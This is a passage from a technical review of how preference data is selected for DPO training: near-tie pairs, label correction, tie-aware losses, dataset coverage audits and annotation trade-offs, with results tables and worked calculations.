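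This ranking is fairly stable. For 300 test pairs, Gao and colleagues also recorded the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The order in which models learned the pairs was similar across 40 runs with different training data and four different models. It also closely matched the ranking by held-out loss, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

Selective DPO trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest held-out loss, in order from easy to difficult. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as ordering them. But ranking the pairs requires six extra models, which take as much training as three passes through the full dataset. Discarding half of the pairs also reduced Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to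 14.5%, compared with 30.4% for DPO, partly because many mathematical pairs were among the difficult ones discarded and partly because the model stopped using the required answer format.

A high held-out loss does not imply a small quality gap. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, then compared the groups' gaps in GPT-4 ratings and in reward model scores. The gaps overlapped so much across groups that neither reliably predicted difficulty. For Mistral, the medium pairs included one that asked for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, and another that asked for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Their labels were correct and the better answer was obvious to anyone who could check it, but the model lacked the skills to tell the answers apart.

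Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled. They reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset, but performance still declined. This rules out only that most of the labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong, and if the pairs were near-ties with about half their labels wrong, reversing them would change almost nothing. Reversing only the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point for both models. Some labels do look wrong, though. In one of the three most difficult pairs, the chosen response to a request for punctuation adds a travel guide, while the rejected one only punctuates the text.

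The best evidence that difficulty depends on the model comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion one on the easiest 71% and the 14-billion one on the easiest 81%. These figures are averages over ten runs per size, but all the runs used one dataset of 7,000 pairs and one reward model as the judge.

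### Using SFT for near-ties

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses near-ties for SFT instead. Its method, MixDPO (a name another 2026 paper also uses), counts a pair as a near-tie if its existing UltraFeedback ratings differ by less than 0.5, as they do for 7,387 of the roughly 61,000 pairs. It first runs DPO on the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then SFT on the chosen responses of the near-ties. A wrong label matters less in SFT because, if the two responses are almost equally good, either is reasonable to imitate.

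Pang and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, using the same two starting models as Gao and colleagues and the held-out losses that they had released. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Starting model | Source and judge | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 18.2% | 24.9% | – |
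| Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 15.1% | 27.1% | – |
| Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |

Selective DPO lost its advantage in the second set of experiments. Both papers took their DPO results from models trained by the developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO, so the lower DPO scores must come mostly from the change of judge. With Llama, Selective DPO still had a much higher raw win rate than DPO (30.4% against 16.8%), which suggests that longer answers explain much of its lead. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour long responses.

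MixDPO has the highest length-controlled win rates but doesn't lead on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 16.6% after MixDPO and 20.4% after DPO, and the Mistral models scored almost the same. GPT-4.1 was the only judge in all of these comparisons.

The threshold for a near-tie also matters. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, about 30% of the pairs went to SFT, and Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. With a threshold of 1.5, half of the pairs went to SFT and the win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. SFT ignores the rejected response, so using it for pairs with a clear difference loses the information in the comparison.

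The method also depends on accurate ratings. Pang and colleagues swapped the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps with the next 10%, so that the near-ties went to DPO and somewhat clearer pairs to SFT. The length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%, which eliminated the whole gain over DPO, though they describe this as robust because it is comparable to other methods. The gain also disappeared when they identified near-ties by a reward model's scores or by how different the two texts were.

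To compare SFT on the near-ties with discarding them, they stopped one run before the SFT stage. Continuing with SFT improved the length-controlled win rate without substantially lowering the raw one, and they suggest that SFT counteracts the tendency to give long answers. The near-ties may therefore help mainly by correcting length. Their chosen responses are probably not especially good examples to imitate, since SFT on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without DPO, reduced Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 0.3%.

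Discarding pairs of similar responses did no better than ordinary DPO when Pang and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback by CHES score. Filtering by the same score had prevented the loss of refusals in the earlier safety experiment. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 9.4% with ordinary DPO, 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs, and 6.2% when they kept half. A filter that prevents harmful displacement in a narrow safety task may therefore remove useful pairs from general data.

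### Labelling ties as ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so annotators who see no difference still have to pick a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace it with two older statistical models that allow ties. One of them, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, supposes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$. If $m$ is the implicit margin, the probabilities are

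$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time:

| Implicit margin | Chosen wins | Tie | Rejected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 4.6% | 0.6% |

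The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome. For a clear pair, training widens the margin, as in ordinary DPO. For a tie, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so training moves the margin towards zero from either side. If a tied pair has a margin of 2, training reduces it with a weight of 0.67, whereas ordinary DPO would increase it with a weight of 0.12.

To test this on translation, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores to make a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to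 summarise Reddit posts.

Adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as chosen, worsened results in all three tasks. The best models were always trained on clear pairs alone. Adding ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model, because the ideal implicit margin is zero for a pair on which annotators would split evenly.

When they labelled the ties as ties, the models did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. The other statistical model, published by Davidson in 1970, gave similar results. In these tasks, a developer can discard ties with little or no loss of quality, but keeping them with the right label achieves the same quality while changing the model less.

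Training on ties also weakened the model's preferences between responses. When ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, with beta at 0.1, the implicit margins on new translation pairs with almost equal scores had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the policy often strongly favoured one of two equally good translations. Adding ties to the training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 with ordinary DPO and to 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Rao-Kupper loss also reduced the average margin for clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.9, but the model became much better at telling clear pairs from ties.

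This evidence comes only from translation and summarisation. BLEURT both selected the translation training pairs and scored the resulting translations, so the results don't show whether human readers would agree about which translations are tied. A small model, PairRM, judged the summaries. Most public preference datasets don't record ties, so a developer would usually have to define them with a threshold on a judge's scores. The MixDPO results show how much can depend on that threshold.

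### Correcting labels during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the policy's own implicit margins to decide during training whether to keep a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. PLC stands for "posterior label correction". After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares each pair's margin with a running average and divides the difference by the standard deviation to get a score, $z$. It then gives each possible action a weight:

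$$\text{keep} \propto \pi_k\, e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad \text{reverse} \propto \pi_r\, e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tie} \propto \pi_t\, e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The loss is a weighted mixture of ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. The constants $\pi_k$, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_t$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the weights change. If no action clearly has the largest weight, the method stays close to ordinary DPO.

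Because $z$ is relative to the average, the method can treat a near-tie as a wrong label. Suppose the average margin has reached 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and a near-tie still has a margin of zero, so its $z$ is −1. If all the constants are equal and both $\tau$ values are 1, the weights are 0.79 for reversing the label and 0.11 each for keeping it and for a tie, although the policy favours neither response.

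The experimental results fit this concern. When Cho and colleagues deliberately swapped 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, 26.5% of the total weight went to reversing labels. That is high, even though some of the other labels were probably wrong too. With 20% of labels swapped, a swapped pair had a higher reversal weight than an unswapped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate dataset with several annotators per pair, the average tie weight was only slightly higher when most annotators called the pair a tie (0.100) than when all annotators agreed (0.081).

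Across the 57 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark that Cho and colleagues tested, PLC-DPO nevertheless won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data. The next-best method won 55.5%. ROPO, which repeatedly filters out suspicious pairs, averaged 46.7% and once fell to 12.7%. On ordinary UltraFeedback data, however, ROPO reached 59.6%, against 60.7% for PLC-DPO, so label correction had little advantage over filtering there.

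One reward model judged almost all of these comparisons. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of 200 comparisons with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and ROPO won 56.5%. On 80 other questions, PLC-DPO won 61.25% and ROPO won 55%, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

Reversing labels helped more than marking ties. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average win rate over four benchmarks was 59.0% with the full method, 57.6% without the tie action and 51.6% without the reversal action. Marking ties became more useful when the data contained many ties. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had exactly equal ratings, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without the added ties. Part of that increase may come from DPO getting worse.

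The method also risks reinforcing the policy's own mistakes. If the policy learns early to prefer longer answers, it gives low margins to pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, and the method then tends to reverse their labels. Warm-up reduces this risk but can't remove a bias that the policy picked up from the dataset. A judge that wasn't trained on the same data could catch such mistakes, but PLC-DPO uses no outside judge.

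### Selecting pairs with a small implicit margin

PLC-DPO treats a low implicit margin as a sign that the label may be wrong, whereas *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* favours pairs with low margins. Favouring these pairs also seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, which discards pairs with high held-out loss, because that loss rises as the implicit margin falls. Margins of 3, 0.5 and −1 give losses of 0.05, 0.47 and 1.31, so Selective DPO would first discard the pair with a margin of −1, which selection by small margin would pick first.

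The argument for choosing pairs with small margins is that they produce large gradients, but this applies only to the model used to compute the margins. The method usually computes them with a different model that has already had preference training. The model to be trained starts with the same weight on every pair, so the selected pairs can at most keep a high weight for longer.

The choice of model used to measure difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues use copies of the model they are about to train, so a low margin suggests that this model would struggle with the pair. A low margin under another, stronger model may only mean that the difference is subtle. The paper reports that the selected subsets beat the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. But in Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs with near-zero implicit gaps did worse than random ones. In Chen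 and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the ties were also the pairs with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt, and ordinary DPO did better without them.

A low implicit margin can have several causes, and only some of them make a pair useless. In the long addition problem from Gao and colleagues' data, the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, so a judge that checks the arithmetic would rate them far apart. But a 7-billion-parameter model that can't add such long numbers has no general rule for preferring the correct digits, so training on other pairs leaves the margin near zero. The margin can also stay small if the starting model already strongly preferred the correct answer, because it measures only what training has changed.

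A short calculation shows what a pair offers for each combination of quality gap and implicit margin. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the better response, and $M$ the implicit margin in favour of that response. A correct label pushes the margin up with weight $\sigma(-M)$, and a wrong label pushes it down with weight $\sigma(M)$. On average, the push towards the better response is

$$p\,\sigma(-M) - (1-p)\,\sigma(M) = p - \sigma(M)$$

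The push turns negative once the model is more confident than the annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 95% of annotators prefer the better response if the quality gap is 3, and 55% if it is 0.2. The table gives the average push for these gaps:

| | Implicit margin of 0 | Implicit margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality gap of 3** | +0.45. The label is probably right, and the model has not learned the difference. | −0.03. The model has already learned the difference, so the pair adds almost nothing. |
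| **Quality gap of 0.2** | +0.05. There is little to learn, and single labels are mostly noise. | −0.43. The model is far too confident, and a tie label would pull the margin back. |

A model learns the most from pairs with a large quality gap and a small margin, provided that it can learn them. Selecting by small margin alone picks these pairs but also near-ties, from which the model learns almost nothing. Selective DPO avoids those near-ties, but it also discards clear pairs that the model has not yet learned. A developer could use a judge to remove the near-ties first and then choose pairs with small margins from the rest. None of these experiments trained a model only on pairs with a large gap and a small margin, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a small model would benefit less from them than a large one.

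Near-ties with a large margin are useful in a different way, because training on them reduces excessive confidence, even with ordinary DPO. If the margin is 4, a label that agrees with the policy pushes the margin up with a weight of only 0.02, while a label that disagrees pushes it down with a weight of 0.98. This fits the smaller spread of margins that Chen and colleagues measured after adding near-ties. A tie label has the same effect without depending on which response a single annotator chose.

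Pairs with a strongly negative margin need the most care. If the dataset's label is right and the margin is −4, the policy has learned the wrong preference, and the pair corrects it with a weight of 0.98. If the label is wrong, DPO pushes just as hard against a correct preference. Selection by small margin ranks these pairs first, and PLC-DPO tends to reverse their labels, but the margin alone can't show whether the policy or the label is wrong. Checking the label with an independent judge is therefore more useful for these pairs than for pairs where the policy and the label agree.

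## How does coverage of what users ask for affect the result?

Filtering and relabelling can only improve the comparisons already in a dataset, and the prompts determine what those comparisons cover. Pairs about coding questions may show that users like a friendly tone, but they don't show whether users want dangerous requests refused or answered, or how frank they want medical advice to be.

### When does a preference carry over to other requests?

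Kim and colleagues' simplified model, with its fixed features and adjustable weights, also shows how training on one pair affects another. Let $d_A$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's in pair A, and $d_B$ the same difference in pair B, which may have a completely different prompt. A training step of size $\eta$ on pair A changes the implicit margin of pair B by

$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_A)\,\langle d_A, d_B\rangle$$

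Suppose the first feature measures how friendly a response is and the second how frank. If the chosen answer in a coding pair is friendlier but otherwise identical, $d_A$ is (1, 0). If a second pair differs only in frankness, $d_B$ is (0, 1), so the inner product is zero and training on the coding pair doesn't affect the second pair. But if a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan, and the better answer is franker but less friendly, $d_B$ might be (−0.5, 1). The inner product is then −0.5, so each step on the coding pair pushes the model towards the worse answer.

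The formula also holds for a small training step on a neural network if you replace the features with the gradients of the log-probabilities. These gradients change during training and don't follow obvious boundaries between subjects, so experiments are needed to find out how training on one subject affects responses on another. The results so far are mixed. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues' summariser did worse on news articles than on the Reddit posts it had trained on. But training on Lee and colleagues' pairs, which were all about mathematics, improved a model's programming and its answers to science questions.

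### What happens after training only on code?

A comparison of public datasets by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, includes a more direct test. They trained eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets separately. One of the datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming. The chosen response is a working program with explanations, and the rejected one is a version with deliberately inserted bugs. The table shows scores before and after DPO on this dataset for two models that had gone through the same SFT:

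| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9% → 70.7% | 72.7% → 84.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.1% → 15.1% | 36.2% → 36.3% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 72.5% → 69.9% | 68.1% → 71.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.0% → 45.1% | 59.2% → 59.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.4% → 53.4% | 60.9% → 61.2% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 76.4% → 69.9% | 73.2% → 70.5% |

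Llama and Qwen both improved by about 12 points at programming. Llama lost 10 points on science questions and Qwen lost none, although both were trained on the same pairs and SFT data, so the effect on other tasks depends heavily on the model. WinoGrande scores fell for all eight models, while IFEval scores rose for four and fell for four.

Some of these losses may have little to do with the narrow choice of prompts. The IFEval score of SmolLM-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, fell by 7.1 points after training on code, but also by 4.1 points after training on HelpSteer, a general dataset. Most of the benchmarks where Llama's score fell are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. They can detect general damage to a model, but they don't measure whether it has learned the wrong preferences about tone, advice or refusals.

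### What do public preference datasets cover?

Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sort every prompt in the five datasets into one of 12 task categories and rate its difficulty and clarity. A reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses to each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts in selected categories for the four general datasets. TuluDPO is the preference data from the Tulu 3 recipe, and the ORPO dataset is named after another training method.

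| | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of pairs | 273,000 | 61,000 | 44,000 | 11,000 |
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
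| Planning | 1.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role play | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Information seeking is the largest category in all four datasets, while planning, editing and role play are rare. But a rare category can still have many pairs if the dataset is large. TuluDPO contains about 5,200 planning prompts and HelpSteer about 640, even though planning's share of HelpSteer is three times its share of TuluDPO.

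The audit doesn't compare these shares with what people ask, so it can't show which categories are too small. The categories also describe the type of task, not what the user wants from the answer. Questions about a capital city and a safe painkiller dose both count as information seeking, but people may want different things from the answers.

The reward model FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of the pairs in these four datasets. Some of the disagreement will be due to the reward model's own errors. FsfairX is also not fully independent of the data, because its training set included UltraFeedback. The judge rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, often because they lacked context or didn't make clear what the user wanted. In the other datasets, it rated fewer than 25% that low.

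Djuhera and colleagues suggest that for mathematics, the number of relevant pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. Multiplying the shares by the sizes of the datasets gives a rough check:

| Dataset | Mathematical pairs | Llama's gain on MATH | Qwen's gain on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| HelpSteer | 350 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,200 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
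| ORPO | 12,800 | +8.3 | +5.7 |
| TuluDPO | 45,600 | +10.6 | +6.9 |

The gains mostly rise with the number of mathematical pairs. The total number of pairs can't fully explain them, because ORPO helped more than UltraFeedback although it is smaller overall. But on grade-school mathematics, ORPO beat TuluDPO with both models despite having far fewer mathematical pairs. Llama's gain from UltraFeedback was also more than half its gain from TuluDPO, although UltraFeedback has only a twentieth as many mathematical pairs. Either a small number of relevant pairs is enough for much of the improvement, or pairs about other subjects also help. This comparison can't show which, because the datasets also differ in their responses and labels.

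### Does restoring missing tasks help?

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the best parts of all five datasets into UltraMix. They first kept only pairs whose prompt was clear and not very easy, and whose chosen response FsfairX scored above the rejected one. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth, so that code wouldn't dominate. After they removed duplicate prompts, about 170,000 pairs remained.

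These filters don't use task type, but they still changed the mix of tasks. Information seeking fell from 38.3% of pairs in TuluDPO to 31.4% after filtering, and reasoning fell from 9.1% to 5.6%. To compensate, Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 pairs that they describe as mathematics and code, then 3,000 high-scoring information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were less clear. Gao and colleagues saw a similar shift when they discarded difficult pairs and lost many of the mathematical ones.

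The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks, including results with only some of the filters:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Filter for preference order only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Filter for prompt clarity only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| UltraMix without the filter for preference order | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| All filters, before the additions (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
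| With the first addition (187,000 pairs) | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With both additions (UltraMix, 190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models. None of the partial versions did better than TuluDPO. Combining more datasets isn't enough by itself. When both were filtered for preference order, Llama scored 54.9 with TuluDPO alone and 51.7 with the combined data.

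Part of UltraMix's lead comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from that benchmark, so unless the developers removed them, the models may have trained on test questions. If TruthfulQA is left out of the comparison, the 170,000-pair version of UltraMix no longer beats TuluDPO on Llama, but the final version still leads by 1.7 points.

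The additions raised the average by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, which is the best evidence in this study that task coverage matters. But the additions also made the dataset 12% larger, and no control run added the same number of pairs without changing the mix. The gains also don't closely match the tasks added. Llama's MATH score rose by 0.8 points after the first addition, meant to improve mathematics, and by 1.5 after the second, which covered information seeking and reasoning. This could be transfer between tasks, as Djuhera and colleagues believe, or random variation, which can't be ruled out because the scores come without error margins.

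The paper also gives two conflicting sets of task shares, so it is unclear how much the mix changed. In one set, adding the last 3,000 pairs to the existing 187,000 raises the share of information seeking from 33.4% to 38.7%, which is impossible because that many pairs can raise a share by only about one point. The other set gives a possible rise, from 31.8% to 32.7%, but implies that only about 7,000 of the 17,000 pairs added first were mathematics or code.

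The recipe treats a task category as missing, and restores it, if its share has fallen too far below its share in the five original datasets combined. Any type of request that is rare in all five therefore remains rare. The recipe doesn't select for safety, and none of the 14 benchmarks tests refusals.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

A developer with a fixed number of labels has to choose between many prompts with two labelled responses each and fewer prompts with more responses each. For example, 1,000 labels can cover 500 prompts with 2 responses each, 125 with 8, or about 8 with 128. Using fewer prompts makes it more likely that a rare type of request is missing. If 1% of users ask about legal disputes, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 0.7% chance of containing no such request. The chance is 28% with 125 prompts and 92% with 8.

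Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested this trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model wrote all the responses, a reward model scored them in place of human annotators, and DPO trained on the best and the worst for each prompt. One test used general instructions. The others used Anthropic's prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives win rates against the untrained SFT model, according to a second reward model and averaged over three runs:

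| Labelled responses per prompt | Prompts used | General instructions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | Half | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | A quarter | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1 in 64 | 52.9% | – | – |
| 128 (64 times the labels) | All | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

Halving the number of prompts did not worsen the results. Using only a quarter of them lowered harmlessness by about 4 points according to the main judge and 3 points according to another judge, PairRM. Helpfulness rose slightly according to the main judge but not according to PairRM. Jinnai and Honda suggest, though their experiment doesn't test this, that a model can learn to be helpful from a few very good examples but needs a wide variety of examples to learn to avoid harm.

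In the first four rows, labelling more responses per prompt also widens the quality gap and improves the chosen response, so these rows can't isolate the effect of prompt coverage. The last two rows both use the best and worst of 128 responses, so the quality gap and the quality of the chosen response are similar. Using all the prompts instead of 1 in 64 raised the win rate by 14.4 points, but it also used 64 times as many training pairs. Separating the effect of prompt variety from that of the amount of training would require a run with 64 different pairs for each prompt in the smaller set.

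Jinnai and Honda's own method avoids the trade-off by using more computation. The model writes 128 responses to every prompt, and a program selects two for labelling that are similar to the model's other responses but different from each other. Similarity to the other responses serves as a substitute for quality. On general instructions, this method gave a win rate of 60.3% with the same number of labels as the first row. On harmlessness it reached 71.6%, almost as high as with 64 times the labels. Without the requirement that the two responses differ, the win rate on general instructions was 55.3%, lower than with two random responses.

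### What if some kinds of comparison are missing?

A dataset can also cover the right topics but lack comparisons on a quality users care about. This happened in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, where they preferred the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise, so only the pairs with two safe responses had a preference for helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues removed pairs in two steps, starting with those that had two unsafe responses:

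| Pairs used | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The first step improved both safety and helpfulness. It removed pairs in which even the chosen response was unsafe, so training on them raised the probability of one harmful answer relative to another. The second step made the model safer still but reduced helpfulness by more than 5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that discarding too much good data can hurt DPO. A developer interested only in safety may have thought the pairs removed in the second step were useless, since they contain no contrast between safe and unsafe responses.

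The model may have become less helpful because it had too few examples of what makes a safe answer useful, or because it started to refuse harmless requests. To see how such over-refusal could arise, suppose the log-odds that a model refuses are $a + b\,h$, where $h$ is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one. If all training pairs involve dangerous requests, each training step changes $a$ and $b$ equally. Raising the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request by 4 then adds 2 to each. A model that refused 2% of harmless requests before training would now refuse 13%.

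Pairs in which the preferred response answers a harmless request and the rejected one refuses it would push $a$ back down, so the model would learn to refuse only dangerous requests. A real model can distinguish requests in many more ways, so the effect may be smaller. Xu and colleagues measured helpfulness as a single score and did not count refusals of harmless requests, so their results can't show whether over-refusal was the cause.

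### When people want different answers to the same prompt

Even if a dataset covers every type of request, people may disagree about the best answer. Suppose that 60% of users prefer an answer that emphasises efficiency and 40% prefer one that emphasises fairness. With many labels on this pair, the DPO loss is lowest at an implicit margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If beta is 1 and the reference model finds both answers equally probable, the policy gives them in the same 60:40 proportion. But if beta is 0.1, the difference in log-ratios is 4.1 and the policy is 58 times as likely to give the majority's answer. The other 40% of users then almost never get the answer they want, although the labels recorded their preference accurately.

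On-policy sampling may not even reveal the disagreement. If a model emphasises efficiency in 98% of its answers and fairness in the rest, only about 4% of its response pairs contain one of each. In the other 96%, annotators who care about fairness cannot express that preference.

Some datasets try to capture such differences. PRISM has comparisons from more than 1,500 people, along with their age, education and other details, and includes conversations about values and controversial topics. Community Alignment, released in 2025, covers several languages and cultures with prompts that bring out differences in values. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained small models on the English part of Community Alignment, on PRISM and on Anthropic's older dialogues. (Pang and colleagues' MixDPO is a different method.)

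One study showed that an average can hide how well a model serves small groups. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO, it measured how much more probable each person's preferred response was than the rejected one. Educational groups with few comparisons in the data tended to have lower values. If 90 comparisons from one group average 2 and 10 from another average −1, the overall average is 1.7, but it falls to 0.5 if each group has equal weight. However, this measure uses the policy's probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, so a group that prefers longer answers would have lower values even before DPO.

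Imai and colleagues' method deals with differences in how strongly people hold a preference. Ordinary DPO uses the same beta for every pair. MixDPO treats beta as a random quantity with a distribution $p(\beta)$ that it learns during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose beta is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, averaging 0.1. At the start of training, each pair has the same influence in MixDPO as in ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1. But if the policy has come to favour the rejected response by 20 units of log-ratio, the pair has only a quarter of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO, because the MixDPO loss treats it as a sign of a weak preference.

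This makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, but it could disadvantage minorities. If most people prefer one kind of answer and a few strongly prefer the opposite, the policy will tend to rank the minority's pairs opposite to their labels, and MixDPO will then reduce the influence of those pairs. The method has no information about who labelled a pair, so it can't distinguish a strongly held minority view from a careless label. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences, not their direction.

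The table gives win rates against each model's SFT version, judged by GPT-4 Turbo on 425 prompts per dataset. The log-normal and gamma versions of MixDPO differ in the assumed shape of the distribution:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
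| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version was never worse than DPO on this measure, though several of its leads are within the standard error of about 2 points. The gamma version produced the 11.2-point gain highlighted in the abstract, but it lost 11 and 17 points on the Anthropic dialogues. On Community Alignment, every method left Pythia worse than its SFT version. GPT-4 Turbo applies a single standard to all answers, so a higher win rate doesn't show that more people got the answer they wanted. On PRISM, however, MixDPO also increased the probability advantage of the responses people preferred, both on average and with each group weighted equally.

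During training, the learned beta distribution narrowed quickly on the Anthropic dialogues and stayed wider on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues interpret its width as a measure of how much people differ. But random labelling errors, weak preferences and opposing views all produce labels that contradict the policy, so any of them could keep the distribution wide. To tell these causes apart, a developer would need several labels from the same people on similar pairs, because a real difference in values should recur, while errors vary from one label to the next.

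## How do training recipes balance the three requirements?

Developers want responses that their model might have written, labels that are clearly right, and prompts that cover what users ask for. These goals conflict because two samples from one model are often about equally good, and discarding the near-ties also discards the prompts that produced them. Published recipes make different compromises, and few include separate tests of each choice.

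### Why the requirements conflict

A developer can widen the gap between on-policy responses by sampling more of them and pairing the best with the worst. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best} - \text{worst}] = d_n\, s$$

where $d_n$ depends only on the number of samples. It is about 1.1 for 2 samples, 2.3 for 5 and 3.5 for 16. Three extra responses therefore add 1.2 standard deviations at first, but the next 1.2 take another 11.

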